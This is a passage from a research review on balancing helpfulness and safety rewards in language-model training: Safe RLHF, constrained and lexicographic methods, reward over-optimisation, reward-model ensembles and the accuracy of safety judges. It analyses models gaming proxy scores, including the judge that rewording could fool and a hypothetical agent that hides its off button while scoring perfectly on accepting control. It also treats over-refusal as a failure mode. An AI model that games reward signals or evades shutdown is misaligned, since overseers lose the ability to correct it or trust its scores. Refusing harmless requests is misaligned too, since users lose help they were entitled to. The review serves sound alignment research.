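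Some well-known datasets don't give refusals this credit for helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), people ranked helpfulness without regard to harm. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a complete, well-organised answer ranks as more helpful than a refusal that warns of the legal risks. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen et al., 2025) extended the method to models that read images. It does reward good refusals, but on the safety scale, which runs from −3 to 3. Bare refusals score 0 or 1, and refusals that give advice score 2 or 3. A product built on either set of labels could still leave a well-explained refusal with a low helpfulness score.

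### How Safe RLHF works

With a constraint on safety, training no longer treats safety and helpfulness alike, because it maximises only helpfulness. Dai and colleagues at Peking University were the first to train a language model this way with human feedback.

Crowdworkers marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions made them easier to answer consistently. Workers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

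The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R with the usual comparison loss. The harm rankings train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss has an extra term for every answer:

> −log σ( s · C(x, y) ), with s = +1 if the answer is harmful and −1 if it is harmless

This term pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which comparisons alone can't establish. Over three rounds of training, the cost models correctly classified between 85% and 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

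Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average cost:

> maximise the average of R, subject to: average of C ≤ threshold

To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm. With the KL penalty left out, the policy trains on the reward

> ( R − λ · C ) / (1 + λ)

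so an extra unit of cost has to bring λ extra units of reward to break even. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the price:

> ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold)

The average cost is a moving average over recent responses, and α sets how fast λ changes. In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost was 5 above the threshold, one update would raise λ to about 1.05. Later updates would be larger, because the change in ln λ is proportional to λ. Once the average cost drops below the threshold, λ falls and training concentrates on helpfulness again.

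At each step, the policy still trains on a weighted sum. The developer chooses an acceptable average cost, and the algorithm searches for the weight that achieves it.

### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small model made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 52,000 open-source instruction-following examples. In each of three rounds, they sampled answers from the current model, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model themselves and added the prompts that succeeded. They set the cost threshold at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

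Human labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. After three rounds of fine-tuning, they judged 2.45% harmful. Helpfulness also improved. In head-to-head comparisons judged by humans, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

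According to the cost and reward models, the first round moved answers towards lower cost, and the second reduced harmful content further. The third mainly raised helpfulness while keeping most answers harmless. This would be expected if λ falls once a model is safe enough.

These figures measure the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels added in later rounds, and Dai and colleagues say the attack prompts helped make the model less harmful. The test itself may also account for some of the helpfulness gains. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that Dai and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness on the same attack prompts. In early experiments by Wachi, Tran and colleagues, a judge that saw such prompts gave safety-trained models higher helpfulness ratings than people did.

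A comparison with fixed weights isolates the effect of the multiplier better. Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the model with the adjustable multiplier still improved more.

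### A constraint is a weighted sum with the right weight

In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match the multiplier. Wachi and colleagues show why, using a safety score g that is high for safe answers. They assume that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, which is easy to satisfy because a model that refuses anything risky would do. Under that assumption there is a single best multiplier λ*, and the best constrained policy is

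> π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) + λ* · g(x, y)) / β )

where r is the helpfulness reward. This is the closed form for an ordinary weighted sum with λ* as the weight on safety. For a single response, enough helpfulness can therefore still pay for a low safety score.

The result suggests that Dai and colleagues may have missed a good value when they tested seven weights, since they tried nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The multiplier's advantage would then be that it finds the weight without a search. It's also possible that changing the weight during training helps in a way the theory doesn't cover, because the theory describes only the best final policy.

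Wachi and colleagues used the same formula to avoid adjusting λ during training. The exponential of a sum is the product of two exponentials, so

> π*(y | x) ∝ πᵣ(y | x) · exp( λ* · g(x, y) / β )

where πᵣ is the best policy for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then take the resulting model as the new starting point and train it for safety, with a KL penalty of β/λ. A higher λ means a weaker penalty, so the second stage can move the model further towards safety. They call the method SACPO.

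Each stage can use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's log-probability as its reward and trains the policy directly on ranked pairs:

> loss = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Wachi and colleagues applied SACPO to Alpaca-7B using the Peking group's preference data. They tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 attack prompts to avoid the problem they had seen in the earlier evaluation. In GPT-4's comparisons, their better models beat those from Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety.

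Stepwise alignment protects safety through the size of λ, not the order of training. Addition gives the same total in either order, so the theory predicts the same policy whether safety training comes first or second. The two orders performed comparably in most of the experiments. They diverged noticeably in some settings, especially when helpfulness training came second with a very weak penalty, and Wachi and colleagues have no definite explanation for this.

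Their bound on how far the policy can fall short of the safety threshold also grows exponentially with the errors in the estimated reward, safety score and multiplier, so it guarantees little if the labels are poor.

### Helpfulness as a tie-breaker

Lexicographic ordering gives safety a stronger kind of priority. It ranks responses by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. No gain in helpfulness can then make up for any loss of safety.

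The demands of giving safety priority depend on how finely the developer measures safety. The first section gave two answers to the fireworks question, A (helpfulness 1.0, safety 0.2) and B (helpfulness 0.55, safety 0.6). A curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety.

| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Product | B, A, refusal |
| h + λs, with λ below 1.125 | A, B, refusal |
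| h + λs, with λ above 1.125 | refusal, B, A |
| Safety score, then helpfulness | refusal, B, A |
| Safe if s is at least 0.5, then helpfulness | B, refusal, A |

With a graded safety score, the refusal wins because it scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6. With a label of safe or unsafe, the two tie on safety, and B wins because it is more helpful. Exact ties are rare on a fine scale, so helpfulness hardly ever affects the result.

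Under the weighted sum, no value of the multiplier λ makes B the sole winner, and at λ = 1.125 all three responses tie. The product, the minimum and the safe-or-unsafe label all select B, so for this prompt a threshold on each response yields the balanced answer.

A lexicographic order can be written as a weighted sum if the scores come in steps. When both scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, a weight of 10 on safety and 1 on helpfulness is enough, because one point of safety then outweighs the largest possible gain in helpfulness, which is 9 points. With scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the weight on safety would have to exceed 100.

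*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) trains models on lexicographic preferences without human labels. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each one for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then uses them all to write an improved answer. The method keeps a prompt only if the improved answer beats every earlier one on both scores, and drops prompts whose scores vary too widely. It then forms pairs of answers in lexicographic order and trains the model on them, giving more weight to pairs with a large gap.

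On test prompts from the Peking group's dataset, GPT-4o's average score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 9.62 to 9.90 for harmlessness and from 5.23 to 7.14 for helpfulness. Huang and colleagues also merged models trained for the two goals. The merge with nine parts harmlessness to one part helpfulness also scored 9.90 for harmlessness, but only 6.17 for helpfulness.

It's hard to tell how much of this is due to the ordering. Because of the filter, the improved answer is better on both safety and helpfulness in every pair that contains it, so those pairs never involve trading one quality for the other. The model did less well on unfamiliar prompts from WildGuard, another collection of safety prompts, where its harmlessness score rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but its helpfulness score fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

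Simpler methods can build such preferences. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes a baseline that selects the more helpful answer if both are harmless and the less harmful one otherwise, then trains on the resulting preferences with DPO.

SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, starts from helpfulness rankings in which each answer also has a yes-or-no safety label, as *Suan* (2026) describes. According to *BSO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, SafeDPO swaps the two answers if the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, so the safe answer is always preferred. It also adds a margin to the DPO loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic because Kim and colleagues didn't derive it from the objective.

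SafeDPO thus replaces a limit on average cost with a rule about individual pairs. It has no multiplier to adjust, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it takes one stage of training, while SACPO takes two. But if pairs of unsafe answers keep their original order, training still favours the more useful of two dangerous answers, whereas the baseline above would favour the less harmful one.

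### Constraining the worst responses

The average cost can be acceptable even when a few responses are terrible. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs, using a method called RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance). HC-RLHF, an earlier method from the same group, constrains the average but requires high confidence that it meets the limit.

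The trained policy dominates the starting model if its cost is no higher at every quantile, including those for the worst responses. A model's 90% quantile, for example, is the cost that 90% of its responses don't exceed.

Full dominance is difficult to train for, so RAD uses a substitute. With Q₀ for the starting model's quantiles and Q for the trained policy's, it requires

> average over all q of max( 0, Q₀(q) − Q(q) ) ≥ κ

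The left-hand side adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile that gets worse. Suppose costs fall by 20 over the best nine-tenths of the distribution and rise by 30 over the worst tenth. The left-hand side is then 18, which satisfies a κ of 10 even though costs rose for the worst responses. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such reversals disappear, and they report that the reversals typically approach zero near the end of training.

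Developers can also weight the quantiles to concentrate on the most harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to judge whether responses were safe, and GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to unseen attack prompts from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Weighting | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
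|---|---|---|---|
| All quantiles equally | 92% (± 5) | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| A single quantile | 88% (± 10) | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Only the highest-cost responses | 97% (± 0) | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Exponentially more weight on high costs | 96% (± 1) | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Safe RLHF, for comparison | 93% (± 0) | | |

Two of the versions here gave fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues say their models consistently gave more. The versions that emphasise high costs did better than Safe RLHF by 3 or 4 percentage points. Exponential weighting kept helpfulness about the same, while training on only the highest-cost responses reduced it. The HarmBench margins are small compared with the variation between the three training runs, which was often 5 to 10 points.

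### Thresholds, oscillation and refusals

A constraint needs a threshold, and critics such as Smith and colleagues doubt that developers will know the right one in advance. Defenders can answer that every rule requires a similar choice, such as the weights in a weighted sum or the reference responses in the log-sigmoid method. A threshold at least expresses the requirement directly, and a developer can revise it. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, treats thresholds as settings to tune in a method that maximises one objective while keeping the others above their limits.

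A limit expressed in cost units can still give a misleading picture of safety. In the RAD experiments, the starting model had an average cost of about zero, which would have met the limit that Dai and colleagues set in their first round, but the cost model classified only 55% of the starting model's responses as safe. Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 in their comparison. A developer has to check a model's responses to learn what a threshold allows.

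Instability is a more practical worry. Agnihotri writes that Lagrangian methods often satisfy their constraints only weakly, or oscillate. Because the multiplier is updated from an average of past costs, it can keep rising after the policy has become safe enough. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and harmful answers return. In the fireworks example, moving λ slightly across 1.125 switches the top-ranked response from the dangerous answer to the refusal.

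Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, also call constrained reinforcement learning expensive and often unstable. They replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO but kept updating the multiplier, which means running DPO repeatedly. Wachi and colleagues think the multiplier shouldn't change during training, because measurements of a language model's safety are too noisy to guide the updates. In one version of their method, they train for safety with a deliberately high λ, then average the parameters of that model and the helpfulness-only model. Changing the proportions in the average shifts the balance between safety and helpfulness without further training. Ji and colleagues found constrained training highly unstable with images, so they added what they call a budget bound to stabilize it. Gating methods, such as anchor gating,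 need no multiplier because they withhold credit for one reward until another is satisfied.

Another option is to calculate the multiplier λ once. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, sample responses from a fixed model on a small calibration set of prompts. They estimate the average cost at a given λ by weighting each response by exp((r − λc)/β), where c is its cost. That average never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the value that meets the limit. The developer then generates several responses to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. Calculating λ once avoids oscillation, but the value may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration set.

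The most serious objection to strict priority is that it rewards refusing everything. Wachi and colleagues report that Safe RLHF often produces "exaggerated safety behaviors", meaning harmless but unhelpful answers. Defenders can reply that a constraint gives no lasting credit for safety beyond the threshold. If a model refuses everything, its average cost is far below the limit, so the weight on cost, λ, falls and training starts to favour more helpful answers. A lexicographic order with a yes-or-no safety label has a similar effect, because a refusal and a safe, useful answer tie on safety and the useful answer wins on helpfulness.

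The reply fails when a lexicographic order uses finely graded safety scores. If a refusal always scores slightly higher for safety than a careful answer, the refusal always wins. Grading refusals by quality, as Ji and colleagues do, makes the winning refusal more informative but doesn't stop it from winning. *AlphaAlign* (2025) gives safety priority in a milder way. It adds a helpfulness reward to a safety reward but never makes the helpfulness reward negative for a safe answer. A bare refusal therefore isn't penalized for being unhelpful, but a better safe answer can still earn more.

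## The case that the scores are protected and not the safety property

A conjunctive aggregate or a constraint uses only the reward models' scores. If a dangerous response gets a high score from the safety model, or is dangerous in a way that no reward model measures, every rule described so far will treat it as safe. Sceptics conclude that the rules protect the scores, which may be a poor guide to safety.

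Li and colleagues distinguish failures caused by how rewards are combined from failures caused by a reward that is wrong or missing. They study the first kind, which can occur even when every reward measures something worthwhile, as when their model learned to give short wrong answers. A better rule for combining rewards can fix such failures, but it can't fix a wrong or missing reward. Even when no score can rise unless another falls, a policy can still score poorly on the true reward.

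### Qualities that no reward model measures

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens when an objective leaves out something a person cares about. Their model describes the world by L attributes that matter to the person, whose utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy's value until it can go no higher.

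If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

The proof requires only that the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. The weighted sum, product, geometric mean and soft minimum all meet these conditions when scores are positive. The strict minimum rises only when the lowest score does, but the argument still works because the robot can spread the freed resources over every attribute in the proxy. It also works when safety is a constraint, because the robot can put the resources into helpfulness and leave the safety score unchanged.

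Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers put only those two in the proxy.

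If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of them and zero for the other two attributes. Utility is then 14.1. Replacing the sum with the product or the minimum gives the same result, because both are also highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1. Conjunctive aggregates like these balance the attributes they include but do not protect the others.

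A second result is that utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns relative to the resources it requires. Second, a neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough to do that much damage. In the version of the example above, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

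The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimisation, but a chat model's training stops well short of that, especially with a KL penalty. The qualities of a response also don't always compete for the same resources, since a more accurate answer may also be more honest. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how much a given training run will damage an unmeasured quality.

Something similar happens in practice. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write summaries that were factually consistent with the source. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, and the reward didn't measure how informative the summaries were.

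An objective can also cover the right quality but define it too narrowly. Smith and Pihlakas, who argue for conjunctive rules, worry about this in their own proposal. They imagine an agent that maximises economic output and has a separate objective to let people switch it off. The agent hides the off button but never stops anyone from pressing it, so its score for accepting human control stays perfect.

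They suggest rewarding the agent for making the button as easy to reach as possible, for example through a public web page, so that the objective is graded rather than pass-or-fail. But the agent can trade away a graded objective if the economic gain is large enough. They consider making it an absolute constraint instead, and they aren't sure that a safe way to trade such objectives exists.

### Choosing among many candidates

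Even if a developer measures the right quality, the measurement will contain errors, and optimisation can select for them. Suppose the developer samples several responses to a prompt, discards those the safety model rejects and returns the most helpful of the rest. Suppose also that 10% of responses are unsafe, that the safety model wrongly passes 5% of these, and that unsafe responses are always more helpful than safe ones.

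The probability that a given candidate is unsafe and passes is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The developer returns an unsafe response whenever at least one of n candidates is of this kind, which has probability

> 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The chance that the safety model misjudges at least one candidate is 0.5% for one candidate, about 8% for 16, 39% for 100 and over 99% for 1,000. The model is equally accurate in each case, but more candidates give it more chances to make a mistake, and the helpfulness score then selects the misjudged candidate.

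Changing the rule for combining scores doesn't help if the safety model gives unsafe responses the same top score as safe ones. When the safety score is 1, the product and the minimum of the two scores both equal the helpfulness score. An unsafe response with that score also meets any safety threshold, and under a lexicographic order that compares safety first, it ties with safe responses on safety and beats them on helpfulness.

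The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one assumption, and the percentages are how often the developer returns an unsafe response.

| Assumption | 1 candidate | 16 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5% | 7.7% | 39% |
| Safety model passes 0.5% of unsafe responses | 0.05% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Safety model passes 15% of unsafe responses | 1.5% | 21% | 78% |
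| Safety model passes every unsafe response on 5% of prompts, and none on the rest | 0.5% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Unsafe responses are no more helpful than safe ones | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| No safety model | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% |

The safety model helps, since without it 16 candidates would produce an unsafe response 81% of the time. But making it ten times more accurate only allows about ten times as many candidates at the same risk. The calculation also assumes that mistakes on different candidates are independent. If they are concentrated on particular prompts, the risk levels off at the share of prompts affected.

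The fifth row matters most for the dispute. If harmful detail doesn't make a response more helpful, selection doesn't favour the safety model's mistakes, and the risk stays about the same however many candidates there are. The risk is greatest on prompts such as the fireworks question, where more exact figures would make an answer both more useful and more dangerous.

Weakening the KL penalty in reinforcement learning has much the same effect as adding candidates when choosing among finished responses. Suppose that under some aggregate, safe responses score 0.6, unsafe responses that pass score 0.9, and unsafe responses that fail score 0. Suppose also that unsafe responses that pass make up 0.5% of the starting model's responses. According to the closed form in the first section, the best policy produces them 10% of the time if β is 0.1, and 69% of the time if β is 0.05.

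### How over-optimisation grows

In the example, the safety model's errors are simple and fixed. Learned reward models have more complicated errors, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against them. The experiment needed far more preference labels than the OpenAI researchers could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them, optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

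They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed

> best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)
>
> reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

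where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. In both formulas the gold score rises at first and later falls, even as the proxy score goes on rising.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

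The researchers proposed the formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately.

Larger reward models and more data both reduced over-optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

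The fall in the gold score shows that random error isn't the whole problem. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected gold gain would then be a fixed share of the proxy gain:

> variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of every proxy gain would be real, so more optimisation would never make the actual results worse. Since it did, either the noise distribution had a different shape or the policy found responses where the proxy was systematically wrong.

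Later work found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to GPT-4's judgements of these policies. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

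Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain is then at most

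> σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It is a rough measure of how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to another.

Each term inside the minimum is a separate limit. A policy that stays close to its starting model can't gain much even with perfect information, which gives the limit in K. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most the data can do is help the policy pick the best relevant one. The largest of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number, which is where the logarithm comes from.

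To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reachable with up to 8,192 candidates. With their smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57.1% for M. If the square root is right, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the highest reachable score by only about 40%.

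Aouad and colleagues also discuss *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model. In that paper's model, when an agent pursues an imperfect objective over a large enough set of possible outcomes, the result is catastrophic with high probability.

All the experiments with gold models are limited as evidence about safety, because the gold model is itself a reward model and because they optimise a single score. None of them measures what people would have thought of the final responses. If a developer has less data on safety than on helpfulness, the law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the safety score would stop being a useful guide at a smaller KL divergence, while helpfulness was still improving. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

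### Several models of one quality

Because a single reward model can make mistakes, a developer can train several and avoid relying on any one of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers then combined the five scores by taking their average, their minimum, or their average minus a multiple of their variance.

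"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" argues that using the minimum of five reward models' scores prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. The researchers repeated the gold-model experiment with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the plain average led to over-optimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model.

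Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which made the policy perform noticeably worse.

These formulas look like the conjunctive aggregates, but their scores mean something different. Five safety models give five estimates of the same quantity, so the lowest is a cautious estimate of safety. A helpfulness score doesn't estimate safety, so it can't correct a safety model that overrates a dangerous response. Coste and colleagues' argument for taking the minimum requires at least one sound estimate of each quality. A developer who wants both kinds of protection could take the lowest of several safety scores, then combine it with the helpfulness score.

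In the selection example, adding a second safety model whose mistakes were independent of the first's would cut the risk with 100 candidates from 39% to 2.5%, because only 0.25% of unsafe responses would pass both. But if every available model makes the same half of the first model's mistakes, at least 2.5% of unsafe responses will pass however many models the developer adds, and the risk will never fall below 22%.

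Eisenstein and colleagues found that such shared mistakes are common. At each model size, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two built on different pretrained models scored the same 16 candidates, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. Reward models built on the same pretrained model agreed more, and tended to overrate each other's top-scoring responses.

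The evidence favours ensembles whose reward models differ in pretraining. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose models differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score worked less well than the other ways of combining scores. The differences were usually small, and the plain average was at or near the top. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, while Coste and colleagues used a gold model's labels, which may explain some of the disagreement.

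Even the more varied ensembles failed when all the members rewarded the same irrelevant feature. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's responses after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that differences between the members' scores reflect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. Far from that data, the members can all make the same mistake and so give similar scores.

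Newer designs mostly try to reduce the computation that ensembles need or make them more robust. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists methods that attach several scoring layers to one shared network, and others that average the parameters of several reward models. Sharing a network saves computation, but the results on pretraining suggest it would also make the scoring layers more likely to share mistakes.

### How accurate safety scores are

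The selection example assumed that a safety model passes 5% of unsafe responses. Published tests, including those of the Safe RLHF cost models, suggest that error rates are roughly that high on ordinary material.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models. On each of 450 safety prompts, a model had to score one refusal above three responses that complied. The leading models succeeded on 88% to 97% of the prompts, compared with 25% for guessing. On the remaining 3% to 12%, at least one complying response scored at least as high as the refusal. The test compares scores and sets no threshold, so these figures don't measure the share of unsafe responses a model would pass.

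A reward model's good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that results could get significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

Reward models seem to be less accurate on less familiar inputs. *Reward Auditor* (2025) examined them under altered conditions and found that they were generally fragile on safety, with nearly all at high risk of failing. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested language models that judge harm from written instructions. They were good at recognising refusals as safe, but they also rated responses as harmful when these agreed to help and then supplied nothing. One judge gave such responses an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions said to treat them as harmless. If a judge reacts to wording in this way, a policy may be able to improve its safety score by rewording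 its responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst figures. It compares four safety judges with more than 6,600 human labels for responses that four open models gave to adversarial prompts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

In that study, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the easy cases, so the result doesn't mean that safety judges are useless in general. The selection also prevents the study from measuring how often a judge passes a dangerous response, the error that matters most when a policy trains against a safety score. The labellers rated whether the model attempted to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

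The study does support the argument about selection. Methods that generated many responses and looked for one a judge would flag turned up many false alarms. Training selects for responses the judge will pass, so by the same logic it should turn up responses that the judge wrongly rates as safe.

### Replies to the sceptics

Developers can add reward models for properties that the existing ones miss. Smith and Pihlakas favour a large number of overlapping objectives because a gap in one is more likely to be covered by another. In the recommendation example, adding diversity to the proxy raises the final utility from 14.1 to 17.3, although community well-being still ends at zero. Guaranteeing that safety is protected would require a complete list of objectives.

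Adding safety models can also increase the share of safe responses that are rejected. If each of five models wrongly rejects 3% of safe responses and their mistakes are independent, requiring all five to approve rejects 14% of safe responses. The policy may then learn to refuse requests it could have answered safely.

Retraining the reward models deals more directly with errors that appear during training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagree more as training changes the policy's responses. New labels on the policy's current responses can correct this, and Dai and colleagues collected such labels in each of their three rounds.

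Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some theoretical support for updating the objective. They show that the person gains by regularly replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. In the recommendation example, those are the attributes with the lowest values, so the designers would add well-being to the proxy once well-being had fallen far enough. The guarantee assumes that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and lowers an attribute outside the proxy only when this helps it raise one in it. Without the second assumption, the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off at once.

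The person must also notice which attributes have fallen. A developer who never checks for some kind of harm won't know when to add it to the scores, so retraining depends on someone looking beyond what the scores already measure. In the theory, the robot could instead hold every unmeasured attribute constant, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do when nobody has a list of them.

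Stopping early limits the damage without a better reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues recommend a limit on KL divergence that grows with ln(pM), so that a developer with little data stops sooner.

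It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true quality has peaked. A limit that works for one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, and Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so their limit is untested in reinforcement learning.

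A developer can also cap the reward. The log-sigmoid transformation does this gradually, and Wang and colleagues advise making it level off within the range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. When they trained on the untransformed sum of rewards, performance declined as the policy moved far from its starting model. Training on the transformed rewards gave better results at every level of KL divergence from that model, as measured by an evaluator model not used in training.

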